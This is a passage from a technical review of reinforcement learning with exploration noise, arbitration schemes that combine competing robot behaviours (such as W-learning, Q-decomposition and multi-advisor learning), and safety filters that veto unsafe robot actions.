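There are two general ways to learn the policy, which differ in the action they store. The Expected approach stores the executed action and puts the exploration into the update target, like Expected Sarsa with a fixed α:

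$$q(s,a_{\text{exec}}) \leftarrow q(s,a_{\text{exec}}) + \eta\Big[\,r + \gamma\Big((1-\alpha)\max_b q(s',b) + \alpha\sum_b\pi_0(b \mid s')\,q(s',b)\Big) - q(s,a_{\text{exec}})\Big]$$

The Surrogate approach stores the selected action and applies the ordinary Q-learning update:

$$q_\alpha(s,a_{\text{sel}}) \leftarrow q_\alpha(s,a_{\text{sel}}) + \eta\big[\,r + \gamma\max_b q_\alpha(s',b) - q_\alpha(s,a_{\text{sel}})\big]$$

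Here the exploration enters through the data, as the brake did when the learner stored selected actions. The two kinds of value are related by

$$q_\alpha(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,q(s,a) + \alpha\sum_b \pi_0(b \mid s)\,q(s,b)$$

The last term is the same for every action, so both approaches rank the actions identically. For example, if the values of the executed commands are 10, 8, 6 and −20 and α is 0.1, the values of selecting them are 9.1, 7.3, 5.5 and −17.9.

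The simple Surrogate update does not guarantee that an epsilon-greedy agent's estimates converge. The agent always selects the action that currently looks best, and the update records its random moves under that selection, so it may never record any other selection in a given state. A fuller version of the algorithm therefore keeps both tables of values. When the exploration policy acts, the result would have been the same whatever the agent had selected, so the algorithm uses that result to update every action in the state. When the agent's own selection takes effect, the algorithm updates the other actions from the q table. Shani and colleagues proved that both this version and the Expected version converge if the agent keeps trying every action and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.

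They also proved that executing the α-optimal policy with less exploration than it was trained for never lowers its expected return. Another policy may still do better without exploration. In the cliff example, the top-row policy improves from −22 to −17 when the noise stops, but the edge route then earns −13. Reducing exploration further can also undo some of the gain. In one of their examples, with α = 0.25 and a π₀ that often leads to good outcomes, the return is 0.7875γ at full exploration, 0.81γ when the share falls to 0.1 and 0.80γ when it falls to zero.

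How much return does an exploring agent give up? If its value estimates are off by at most δ, the largest shortfall from the optimal policy without exploration satisfies

$$\big\|V_* - V_{\dot\pi}\big\| \;\le\; \frac{\alpha L}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2(1-\alpha)\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

L is the largest expected loss from letting the exploration policy act once and then behaving optimally. In the previous section's terms, it is the average unavoidable loss from an override in the worst state. The second term shows that the agent's own mistakes matter less the more often π₀ acts. This benefit of exploration is modest, since α = 0.1 reduces the error term by only 10 percent. Shani and colleagues state that they did not prove that the exploration-conscious problem is easier to solve than the original.

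### Results in a maze, Atari games and simulated robots

In the tabular test, Shani and colleagues put a barrier with a narrow passage in a 4-by-12 cliff grid. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 for falling, and received a tiny reward for visiting the first three cells above the cliff. It needed a high exploration rate, 30 percent, to get through the passage often enough to learn about the far side. Over 2,000 runs, both exploration-conscious methods learned which regions to avoid faster than Q-learning. But at 30 percent random moves, the optimal policy under the exploration-conscious criterion keeps the agent on the left side of the barrier instead of sending it toward the goal. Lowering the rate to 10 percent in and next to the passage reduced this bias and improved the exploration-conscious methods' results, but did not help Q-learning.

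For the deep-learning tests, they changed only the update rules of two standard algorithms. In five Atari games, they modified Double DQN, which corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values. The agents chose random moves 1 percent of the time in training and 0.1 percent in testing. For six simulated robots, they modified DDPG, in which one network selects a continuous action and another estimates its value. They added Gaussian noise (σ = 0.2) to the actions in training and none in testing. The table compares each standard algorithm with its Surrogate version.

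| Task | Standard, training | Surrogate, training | Standard, test | Surrogate, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 350 | 357 | 402 | 392 |
| Fishing Derby | −45 | −8 | −37 | −3 |
| Frostbite | 1,191 | 1,908 | 1,720 | 2,686 |
| Q\*bert | 13,221 | 14,240 | 15,627 | 16,082 |
| River Raid | 8,602 | 11,476 | 9,049 | 12,846 |
| Ant | 809 | 993 | 1,611 | 1,754 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,255 | 3,848 | 2,729 | 4,579 |
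| Hopper | 1,864 | 2,566 | 3,099 | 3,037 |
| Humanoid | 1,281 | 1,703 | 1,688 | 2,154 |
| Inverted pendulum | 694 | 998 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Walker | 1,722 | 2,587 | 3,031 | 3,501 |

The Surrogate version scored higher in training on all eleven tasks, as the theory predicts. Hopper, a one-legged robot, shows the cliff pattern most clearly. The two versions perform about equally well there without noise, but with noise the standard version scores 60 percent of its test score and the Surrogate version 84 percent. Noise may not explain all of the gap between training and test scores, since the training scores come from policies that were still learning.

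More surprisingly, the Surrogate version had better test scores on nine of the eleven tasks, even though the standard algorithms have the right objective for tests, which involve little or no exploration. A likely reason is that an agent that avoids disasters while exploring survives longer and collects more useful experience. The Expected version gave smaller and less consistent gains. In Frostbite, its training score was 794, below the standard algorithm's 1,191.

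The gains would probably be smaller elsewhere. Shani and colleagues picked Atari games in which one wrong move can end the episode, and some of the differences, such as those in Breakout and Ant, are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The Atari agents also used the simple Surrogate update, which has no convergence guarantee.

### Training with noise and deploying without it

If a policy is optimal under epsilon-greedy noise, reducing the noise cannot make it perform worse. Shani and colleagues also proved that this is not true of Gaussian noise. For example, a robot that has to steer past a post might earn 1 point if its steering value is between 0.5 and 1.5 to either side, and nothing otherwise. With σ = 1, aiming at the middle of one gap succeeds 44 percent of the time, while aiming straight at the post succeeds 48 percent of the time, because the noise often carries the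 robot to one side or the other. Aiming at the post is the best policy under this noise, but without noise it makes the robot hit the post every time.

Engineers nevertheless often train a noisy policy and deploy its noise-free version, because a controller that acts at random is hard to certify or to debug. Montenegro and colleagues analysed what this costs. Let J_noisy(θ) be the expected return of a policy with parameters θ when each action includes noise of size σ, and J_det(θ) its return when the noise is off. If the actions have d dimensions, then

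$$|J_{\text{det}}(\theta) - J_{\text{noisy}}(\theta)| \le L\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$$

In this formula, L measures how steeply the return can change with the actions. The policy that is best with noise falls short of the best noise-free policy by at most twice the amount the formula gives. The factor of two arises because noise can make the chosen policy look better than it is and the best noise-free policy look worse. Montenegro and colleagues also constructed a case in which the shortfall is at least 0.28 L√d σ, so no analysis could improve the bound by more than a constant factor.

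The bound is most useful for showing how the loss scales. L can grow with 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99, so for a particular robot the bound may be far above the actual loss. If the reward jumps, as it does at the edges of the post, L may not exist.

Reducing the noise in training reduces the loss at deployment but slows learning. With a fixed noise level, the amount of experience that guarantees an error of at most e grows as 1/e³, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a further error due to the noise remains. To remove that error too, the designer has to shrink the noise along with e, and the amount of experience then grows as 1/e⁵ or 1/e⁷, depending on how smooth the problem is. Halving the permitted error then takes 32 or 128 times as much experience, compared with 8 times when the noise is fixed.

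Montenegro and colleagues tested the trade-off on three simulated robots, with noise variances from 0.01 to 100. The gap between the noisy and noise-free returns widened as the noise grew, but the best noise-free policies came from intermediate noise levels. With noise on the actions, the best variance was 1 for Swimmer and 10 for Hopper and HalfCheetah. The policies were linear and each setting was run only five times, so these particular values are unlikely to carry over to large networks.

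Removing the noise can also make a policy exceed a limit it met during training, because it changes costs, such as energy use or wear, as well as rewards. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to tasks with limits on expected costs. It proves that, under assumptions about smoothness and the absence of bad local optima, its algorithm approaches the best noise-free policy that respects the limits. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) makes a related connection for systems that change continuously in time, using noisy policies that concentrate on a noise-free one as exploration shrinks.

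The alternative is to optimise the noise-free policy from the start and use noise only to collect data. DDPG, the continuous counterpart of Q-learning, works this way. According to *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), the underlying method's gradient estimates vary less, and it separates exploration from the policy being optimised. Optimising the noise-free policy is the right objective if every selected action will take effect after deployment, but the training scores above show how much such a policy's score can drop while the noise is still on.

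### Robustness from maximum-entropy learning

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning treats randomness as part of the goal. It adds a bonus for unpredictability to the reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \tau\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$$

The entropy 𝓗 is zero if the policy always selects the same action and highest if it selects all actions equally often. The best policy for this objective samples actions from a softmax, with temperature τ, over values that include future entropy bonuses. Unlike epsilon-greedy noise, this randomness is greatest where several actions are about equally good.

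Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that such training protects against some changes in the environment. When τ is 1, the objective equals the ordinary return with the reward changed to r − log π(a | s). They first showed that this is the worst reward function an adversary could choose from a certain set, given the policy. The adversary raises the reward for actions the policy rarely takes relative to those it takes often, so it can do less damage to a policy that spreads its choices across more actions.

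The next step extends this to the transition probabilities. An adversary that makes good outcomes less likely lowers the expected return much as one that lowers the reward does. For positive rewards r, Eysenbach and Levine derived the guarantee

$$\min_{\tilde p \in \tilde{\mathcal P}} J(\pi;\tilde p,r) \;\ge\; \exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r) + \log T\big), \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r + \mathcal{H}[s' \mid s,a]$$

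Here p denotes the transition probabilities in training, and the adversary chooses p̃ from a set 𝒫̃ of similar ones. The minimum size of this set increases with the policy's total entropy, so the guarantee covers larger changes when the policy is more random.

The guarantee requires training on a different reward, r̄. The logarithm in r̄ penalises very low rewards heavily, and the second term favours actions with unpredictable results, where an adversary has less to exploit. Computing the second term requires knowledge of the environment, unless outcomes are equally unpredictable everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine stress that maximum-entropy learning is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on. They also note that the set of changes their guarantee covers differs from the sets used in most robust control, and that the method may not be robust to those.

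Many overrides are equivalent to changes in the transition probabilities, so the result covers some of them in principle. The measure of similarity depends on the ratio p/p̃, which is large when an outcome that was common in training becomes rare. If random moves replace 10 percent of selections, every original transition keeps at least 90 percent of its probability, and the ratio never exceeds 1/0.9. If a monitor always replaces "straight" with "stop" and this makes moving forward impossible, the ratio is infinite, and the guarantee does not cover the change at any level of entropy.

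Eysenbach and Levine compared maximum-entropy policies with standard ones on simulated robot tasks. When they moved the hole in a peg-insertion task by 1.5 or 2 centimetres in the worst direction, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded. In another task, they displaced a puck 20 steps into the episode, and only the policy trained with the largest entropy bonus tolerated the larger displacements. When they changed the masses of simulated robots, maximum-entropy learning with a large bonus did at least as well as two methods that train against an adversary.

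Adding noise to a standard policy did not have the same effect. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy policy moved precisely past costly regions and varied its route once it was clear of them, so it often got around a new obstacle. The standard policy always hit the obstacle. With Gaussian noise, it could avoid the obstacle, but only by straying into the costly regions.

Deploying a maximum-entropy policy without its randomness may therefore remove much of the protection. A deterministic policy has zero entropy, so the guaranteed minimum size of the set of tolerated changes falls to zero, and the robot always takes the same route.

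The evidence for tolerance of overrides is still indirect, because these tests changed objects and obstacles but not the policy's actions. *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control* (2025) also provides only indirect evidence. It compares a policy trained with an entropy bonus against a deterministic one trained with external noise. The entropy-trained policy learned faster and stabilised a simulated quadcopter from a starting position it had never trained on. This shows some ability to recover from unfamiliar states, but not how the quadcopter would fly if something kept altering its motor commands.

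## Compromise between competing behaviours

Arbitration, unlike exploration noise, is mostly systematic. Suppose one of the delivery robot's behaviours follows the route, another avoids pedestrians, and they select different commands. The arbiter, the component that arbitrates, can send only one command to the wheels, so it overrides at least one of the behaviours.

### Four ways to choose one command

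Researchers developed the main arbitration schemes on real and simulated mobile robots between 1986 and 1997. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) introduced the subsumption architecture, which ranks behaviours in layers. In *Motor Schema — Based Mobile Robot Navigation* (Arkin, 1989), each behaviour, or motor schema, outputs a velocity, and the system adds the velocities together. *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997) describes a navigation system in which behaviours vote for and against every candidate command. *W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995) gives control to whichever behaviour would lose most from being overridden.

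| Scheme | What each behaviour supplies | What the arbiter does | What the robot executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsumption | Signals, whenever it has any | Lets a higher layer's signals replace a lower layer's | Usually one layer's command |
| Motor schemas | One velocity vector | Adds the vectors and limits the speed | The sum, which may match no behaviour's choice |
| DAMN | A vote from −1 to +1 on every steering command | Adds the weighted votes | The command with the highest total |
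| W-learning | One action and a weight | Compares the weights | The action with the largest weight, unaltered |

In Brooks's design, layer 0 keeps the robot from touching anything, layer 1 makes it wander, and layer 2 sends it toward distant places that look reachable. Engineers debug layer 0 and then add layer 1 without changing layer 0. A higher layer takes control by replacing signals inside a lower one, which otherwise runs as before. If the higher layer produces no signal in time, the lower layer's command goes through and the robot still behaves sensibly.

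However, the ranking puts the newest layer on top rather than the safest. A badly designed wandering layer could suppress the layer that prevents collisions, whereas a safety monitor has absolute priority. One of Brooks's modules reduces this danger by adding the repulsion from nearby objects to the desired heading before it issues a command, so even a ranked system can contain some compromise.

With motor schemas, the robot's movement is always a compromise between behaviours. One schema pushes the robot away from obstacles. The push is zero beyond a chosen distance and grows linearly as the robot gets closer. Other schemas draw the robot towards a goal or keep it on a path. The method is fast because each schema calculates only one vector, for the robot's present position. Arkin's robot used it to travel along corridors and between obstacles outdoors, at about 0.1 metres per second.

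The method fails where the vectors cancel. If an obstacle blocks the whole pavement, the push away from it can balance the pull onwards, and the robot stops. On a pavement, Arkin weakens the path schema until the robot has gone round the obstacle. In a corridor, that would drive the robot into the wall, so the robot stops and requests another route from a higher-level planner. Arkin also tried adding a small random velocity, which moves the robot off points where the other vectors balance.

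### When left plus right makes straight on

Cancelling vectors can also drive the robot into an obstacle, which is worse than stopping it. Suppose a bollard stands directly ahead. The route-following behaviour selects 30 degrees left, because the next turning is on the left, and the kerb-avoiding behaviour selects 30 degrees right. The sideways parts of the two velocities cancel and the forward parts add up, so their average points straight at the bollard.

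Both behaviours would have rejected that command, but each outputs only a single vector, which gives its preferred action and no information about the alternatives. Averaging two good actions is safe only if the actions between them are also good, and here the ones in the middle lead into the bollard.

Votes carry the missing information. In this invented example, the two behaviours have equal weight:

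| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route following | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| Kerb avoidance | 0.2 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.2 | −2.0 | 1.4 |

Rosenblatt describes a form of arbitration that does not need to average commands. The winning command can still be a compromise, such as a gentle left turn that is no behaviour's first choice but is acceptable to all of them.

Voting helps only if the votes against a bad command reach the arbiter. Some of DAMN's behaviours, such as goal seeking, vote most strongly for a single desired turn, and their votes fall off on either side in a bell curve. If two such curves have the same height and width, and their peaks are less than two standard deviations apart, their sum has a single peak halfway between them, so voting gives the same answer as averaging. DAMN relies on its obstacle-avoidance behaviour to vote against the middle turn, and that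 behaviour usually has most of the weight. The system reached its goals with obstacle avoidance weighted at 0.75 and goal seeking at 0.25, and also with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

DAMN uses a simpler rule to choose speed. Each behaviour sets a maximum speed, and the arbiter takes the lowest, because a compromise between the maximums would exceed at least one of them.

### Learning how much an override costs

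Engineers write the voting rules in DAMN by hand. In W-learning, each behaviour is a module with its own reward function, and it learns both its action values and the weight it puts behind its selected action. Let aᵢ be the action that module i selects in state s. When another module wins, module i updates its weight as follows:

$$W_i(s) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,W_i(s) + \eta\Big[\,Q_i(s,a_i) - \big(r_i + \gamma\max_b Q_i(s',b)\big)\Big]$$

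The term in brackets is the module's expected return from its own action minus an estimate of its return after the override. Suppose a pedestrian is ahead. The avoidance module values going left at 10 and going straight at −20, while the route module values going straight at 8 and going left at 7. Going straight would give the avoidance module 30 less than its preferred action, and going left would give the route module 1 less. The avoidance module therefore builds up the larger weight, and the agent goes left.

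The winning module does not update its weight. If it did, its measured loss would average zero because its own action took effect. Its weight would then shrink until another module overtook it, and the lead would keep switching between modules.

Humphrys tested the method on a simulated robot that had to carry food to a nest while predators moved about at random. The robot had separate modules for food, the nest and predators. Humphrys tried 125 combinations of reward sizes. The best forager gathered 7.22 pieces of food per 100 steps and met 0.05 predators. The ten best predator-avoiders met none, but gathered at most 1.09 pieces. The modules' shares of control, and hence the robot's behaviour, depend heavily on reward sizes that someone still has to choose.

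The modules could also help one another without sharing a goal. Once the robot was carrying food, the food module could receive no more reward until the robot dropped the food at the nest, but the module had no information about where the nest was. Its weight fell, the nest module took over, and the food module regained control after the delivery.

Once the action values are accurate, W measures the average unavoidable loss from one override. As in the earlier section on fragility, this is the return the module loses if it acts optimally from the next state on. The maximum in the formula assumes that the module will be in control from then on, so the formula gives the wrong loss if the module is overridden at the following steps as well.

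### The illusion of control

Each module in W-learning learns its action values by Q-learning, so it evaluates the future as if it will choose every later action, although the arbiter will choose them. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) calls this the illusion of control.

Their own design, Q-decomposition, has each module send the arbiter its action values for all actions. The arbiter executes the action with the highest sum:

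$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i Q_i(s,a), \qquad a = \arg\max_b Q(s,b)$$

The values act as votes, but in units of expected reward. The total is correct only if each module's values describe the same future. Under local Q-learning they do not. Adding the modules' update targets gives

$$\sum_i r_i + \gamma\sum_i \max_b Q_i(s',b) \;\ge\; \sum_i r_i + \gamma\max_b \sum_i Q_i(s',b)$$

On the left, each module picks its own best next action. The robot can execute only one action, so the most it can get is the quantity on the right. Suppose that in the next state one module values left at 10, right at 0 and stop at 6, and another values left at 0, right at 10 and stop at 6. The sum of the maxima is 20, but the best single action, stop, is worth only 12. The error is largest where the modules disagree most, so the robot favours states in which no single action suits every module.

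Sarsa removes the error if each module uses the arbiter's next action a′:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \eta\big[\,r_i + \gamma\,Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\big]$$

Summing these updates over all modules gives the ordinary Sarsa update for a single learner that receives the total reward. In each update, a′ must be the executed action. If a′ is instead the action that the module itself would have selected, the illusion returns. Russell and Zimdars report that local Sarsa leads to a globally optimal policy and local Q-learning to a suboptimal one.

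Sprague and Ballard arrived at modular Sarsa in the same year. They treated each goal as a separate decision process and required the processes to share every action. According to *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2019), their algorithm, GM-Sarsa, is equivalent to Q-decomposition, and both studies found Sarsa the better choice for the modules.

The illusion can make an agent accept the drawbacks of a plan it will never finish. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) describes agents whose modules represent ethical theories. One of its grid worlds contains a runaway trolley, a large man whose body would stop it, and a guard whom the agent must deceive before it can push the man onto the track. A utilitarian module trained with Q-learning would value the lie as if the push were sure to follow. If a module that forbids causing harm then wins the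 vote on whether to push, the agent will have lied without saving anyone. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore use the Sarsa target with the arbitrated action. They also reduce random exploration to zero by the end of training, so that the final values describe the arbitrated policy without noise.

With continuous actions, a module cannot list every alternative. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats tasks in a strict order of priority and uses soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with a smooth version of it:

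$$V_i(s) = \log\int \exp\big(Q_i(s,a)\big)\,da$$

The proposed correction estimates the integral using actions sampled from the arbiter's policy instead of the module's own. Because the estimate divides each term by the probability of sampling it, actions that the arbiter never takes drop out, but the rest are not weighted by how often the arbiter takes them. The module's estimate can therefore remain optimistic about the actions the arbiter permits.

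### A stalemate between three rewards

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example in which the illusion of control stops a robot altogether. The robot is on a grid with three rewards, each one step away in a different direction. Each reward is worth 1 point and has its own adviser, a module that learns only about that reward. The fourth direction is a wall, so moving that way leaves the robot where it is.

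Suppose the advisers use Q-learning. If the robot moves to one reward, it collects 1 point straight away. The other two rewards are then two steps off, and each of their advisers expects the robot to come directly to its own, for a discounted value of γ². If the robot stays put, all three advisers expect to collect at the next step, for γ each. The totals are

$$\text{move: } 1 + 2\gamma^2, \qquad \text{stay: } 3\gamma$$

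At γ = 0.9, moving scores 2.62 and staying scores 2.70, so the robot stays. Because its position hasn't changed, it makes the same choice at every later step and never earns anything. Random tie-breaking would not help, because the two scores are different.

Staying wins whenever γ is between 0.5 and 1, since

$$3\gamma - (1+2\gamma^2) = (2\gamma-1)(1-\gamma)$$

With only two rewards, moving scores 1 + γ² and staying scores 2γ, so moving is always better, by (1−γ)². The stalemate can return even with two rewards if collecting one ends the task. Moving then scores 1, while staying still scores 2γ because each adviser's score assumes that the agent will go on to follow its advice.

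Evaluating the arbitrated policy breaks the stalemate. Under the current policy the robot stays for ever, so every adviser's value for staying is zero. If it moves to one reward instead, only two are left and there is no further stalemate. It goes back through the middle to the next reward and then does the same for the last, collecting points on steps 1, 3 and 5:

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 = 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 \approx 2.47$$

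The arbiter now selects moving, which scores 2.47 against 0 for staying. After the policy has changed, staying for one step and then moving is worth 0.9 × 2.47, or 2.22, so moving is still better.

Laroche and colleagues call evaluation by Q-learning egocentric and evaluation of the arbitrated policy empathic. They proved that advisers that use empathic evaluation reach the best overall policy if every adviser observes the full state. The proof uses the sum of the advisers' values, which satisfies the Bellman equation for the optimal policy when the arbiter always takes the action with the highest sum.

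Meeting this condition sacrifices much of the benefit of splitting a task among advisers, which is largely that each can ignore most of the state. Laroche and colleagues' test game, Pac-Boy, has about 10²⁸ states, but an adviser for one piece of fruit needs only the player's position and whether that fruit is still there, which gives 152 combinations. Such an adviser cannot predict the arbiter's next move, because from the same position the arbiter may go towards its fruit or away from it, depending on fruit the adviser does not observe. The proof of convergence therefore no longer applies. Laroche and colleagues point out that Sprague and Ballard's modular Sarsa has the same weakness.

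Empathic advisers are also harder to reuse. Their values hold for one particular arbitrated policy, so adding a module or changing the weights alters that policy, and every adviser then has to partly relearn its values. An egocentric adviser's values do not depend on which other advisers are present, so an engineer can train it once and combine it with any others.

Laroche and colleagues proved that egocentric advisers cannot reach a stalemate if no action is ever worse for an adviser than losing a turn, as in some scheduling problems. This condition fails in navigation, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. Lowering γ can also prevent a stalemate. If the robot has four possible moves, can undo every move and never receives a negative reward, a γ of at most 1/3 guarantees that there is no stalemate, but the robot then gives little weight to anything more than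 a few steps away.

A third kind of adviser, the agnostic one, evaluates the future as if all later moves will be random. This also prevents the stalemate but makes the robot too cautious. For example, it would avoid crossing a bridge because a random walker would probably fall off.

In Pac-Boy, the player collects fruit in a maze of 76 positions, earning 1 point per piece and losing 10 each time it touches one of two randomly moving ghosts. Egocentric advisers with γ at 0.9 sent the player to the middle of the maze, where it stood still until a ghost came close. These advisers scored barely better than a simple Q-learning baseline. Agnostic advisers did better but rarely collected all the fruit. Empathic advisers with γ at 0.9 came close to the best possible score, and they always converged in these experiments, although convergence is not guaranteed.

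Egocentric advisers with γ at 0.4 did about as well, learned slightly faster and tended to finish the game 20 turns sooner, so the repair was unnecessary in this game as long as the rewards had no noise. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the short-sighted advisers could no longer detect distant fruit, and empathic advisers outperformed them even with a noise variance 100 times larger.

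### Adding values that have no common unit

Correct values can still produce a bad compromise if the modules' rewards are in different units. If one module's rewards are in points and another's are in thousandths of a point, the second module's values dominate every sum. When rewards have no natural common unit, Ecoffet and Lehman divide each module's values by their typical spread across actions before adding them, a method called variance voting.

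Another of their trolley problems shows the effect. The agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit a larger group, here ten people. The utilitarian module counts everyone who comes to harm, and the deontological module counts only harm that the agent causes:

| Option | Utilitarian value | Deontological value |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
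| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

Diverting is not the highest-scoring option for either module, but it scores close to the highest for both. If this is the only decision the agent faces, the spreads are about 4.0 and 1.7, and variance voting diverts the trolley whenever the utilitarian module has between 23 and 88 percent of the total weight.

Ecoffet and Lehman also let the modules learn to vote strategically within a fixed budget. The agent then almost never diverted the trolley, because the module with the greater weight could put its whole budget on its preferred option and win outright. The agent could thus find the middle option only if the votes reflected the modules' actual values.

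Variance voting has its own weakness. Ecoffet and Lehman added a catastrophic option that neither module would choose, which widened the spread of the utilitarian values much more than that of the deontological values. Dividing by the larger spread weakened the utilitarian vote on the ordinary options and, in many cases, changed the agent's decision.

### Blended predictions and added corrections on current robots

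A single policy can also compete with itself. Many robots that use action chunking now start computing the next chunk while they carry out the current one. For any given moment there may then be two predictions, an older and a newer one, and some systems blend them:

$$a_{\text{exec}} = w\,a_{\text{old}} + (1-w)\,a_{\text{new}}$$

The weight w on the older chunk starts near 1 and falls as the newer chunk takes over. Blending smooths the motion, but it does so by averaging the two chunks' actions. If the older chunk passes an obstacle on the left and the newer one passes it on the right, the blended path may lead straight into it.

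Learning adds a further difficulty, which Gao, Nong and colleagues (2026) analyse in *SmoothRL*. In the kind of training they use, a critic, a network that estimates action values, shows the policy which way to change its actions. If the critic scores the newer chunk's own action, it may approve a right turn that the robot never makes. It has to judge the blended action instead. By the chain rule, the policy then receives only part of the signal:

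$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_{\text{new}}} = (1-w)\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_{\text{exec}}}$$

Near the join between chunks, where smooth motion matters most, 1−w is small, so the policy learns little. The method must also rerun the policy for every chunk that contributes to the blend. Gao and colleagues leave blending to future work. They execute the policy's output directly and penalise abrupt motion.

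The robot selects 30 actions per second and receives a new chunk of 32 every 200 milliseconds. By the time a new chunk arrives, the previous one has already supplied the actions for the new chunk's first six steps. The robot executes the new chunk's next six actions, and the following chunk replaces the remaining 20. The critic takes as input the six actions already under way and the six the robot will execute next, but only the latter six pass a learning signal to the policy.

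The policy itself is a compromise between two networks. A large pretrained model, π0.5, proposes the actions and does not change during this training. A small network adds a correction of at most 0.05 to each of the 20 numbers that control the arms. This is vector addition again, but the limit keeps the sum close to a proposal that already nearly works. Gao and colleagues measured the percentage of successful attempts on three tasks, before training and after 150 and 250 practice episodes:

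| Task | Attempts per test | Pretrained model alone | After 150 episodes | After 250 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tossing an object into a bin | 18 | 39 | 72 | 94 |
| Capping a pen | 12 | 8 | 67 | 83 |
| Cutting open a taped box | 10 | 30 | 20 | 90 |

The gains are large even for so few attempts, but the tests used the same starting positions as the training, each task had only one training run, and a human operator stepped in during training. Gao and colleagues did not run a version whose critic ignored what the robot executed, so the results support small learned corrections in general more than this particular treatment of overrides. The pretrained model mostly missed in a consistent direction, for example by placing the blade too far to the left of the box's seam. A small correction can fix that kind of error, but a correction limited to 0.05 would not fix a model that reached for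 the wrong object.

### Sharing control with a person

A person can take part in the arbitration in the same ways as another behaviour. DAMN converted a remote operator's desired steering into votes that peaked at that command and fell away on either side, so obstacle avoidance could still outvote the operator. Gao and colleagues offer two other arrangements, in which the operator either takes over completely or adds a correction to the action the policy selects.

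In the tossing task, operators did much better when they added corrections to the policy's throw than when they took over. With the bins farthest from the robot, they succeeded about 80 percent of the time with corrections and about 30 percent with takeovers. An operator who takes over has to produce the whole swing, including its speed, while a correction keeps the policy's timing and changes only the aim. Some of the difference may come from the devices, since operators used a virtual-reality controller to take over and a small joystick to make corrections. Gao and colleagues still prefer a complete takeover for precise tasks in which the policy's motion is far from what is needed.

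In both arrangements the system records the action the robot executed, whoever chose it, and the critic's input includes any human action still under way. Beyond those few actions, the update target uses the policy's own next selection, as if the operator will not step in again. That assumption is right for a robot that will work alone after training. If the robot will always share control with a person, the assumption would be the illusion of control again, and the policy could learn to begin throws that the operator regularly redirects.

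## How safety monitors veto and replace actions

Unlike an arbiter, a safety monitor blocks any command that fails its test, no matter how much reward the policy expects from it. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) reviewed the main designs and showed that they have the same three parts: a set of states from which the robot can stay safe, a test for each selected action, and a rule for choosing the replacement.

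### The safe set, the test and the replacement

A designer starts by listing the failures that must never happen, such as hitting a wall. A robot that has not yet failed may already be unable to avoid failure. Suppose it is 0.3 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. If its brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second every second, it needs 0.5 metres to stop, so braking can no longer prevent a collision. A safe set contains only states from which some policy can prevent failure forever. It is easy to find a small safe set, since a parked robot that never moves is safe, but much harder to find one large enough for the robot to do its job.

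The policy that keeps the robot inside the safe set is the fallback, which for the delivery robot could be full braking. A selected action passes the test if the fallback will still work after the robot has executed it. With Ω for the safe set and Δ for the result of the test, this is

$$\Delta(s,a) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; s \text{ is not a failure, and } s' \in \Omega \text{ for every disturbance considered}$$

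Hsu and colleagues proved that the robot then stays safe whatever its policy selects, provided that it starts in a state where the fallback passes the test and the monitor lets through only actions that pass. Each such action leads to a state where the fallback still works, so the robot always has at least one acceptable action at the next step. This holds even if the robot never uses the fallback.

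Many monitors require more than a bare pass. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) writes the test as Δ(s,a) > Δ_min, so a designer can raise the threshold Δ_min to make the monitor intervene earlier. The main designs compare as follows:

| Monitor | An action passes if | After a veto, the robot executes |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A simple, verified controller can still recover | The simple controller's action |
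| Shield | Every possible next state still allows the robot to obey the rules | Another action that passes |
| Control barrier function | The safety margin does not shrink too fast | The permitted action nearest to the selected one |
| Predictive | A simulated plan leads from it to a known safe state | The fallback, or the first action of the nearest safe plan |
| Value-based | The worst-case margin stays at or above zero | The action that best avoids failure |

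### Simplex and shields

In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally runs the system while a simple, verified controller stands by. Decision logic switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover. Errors in the complex controller then don't make the system unsafe, because safety depends only on the simple controller and the switching logic. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) argue for monitors on similar grounds in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, since controllers learned from data often lack formal guarantees.

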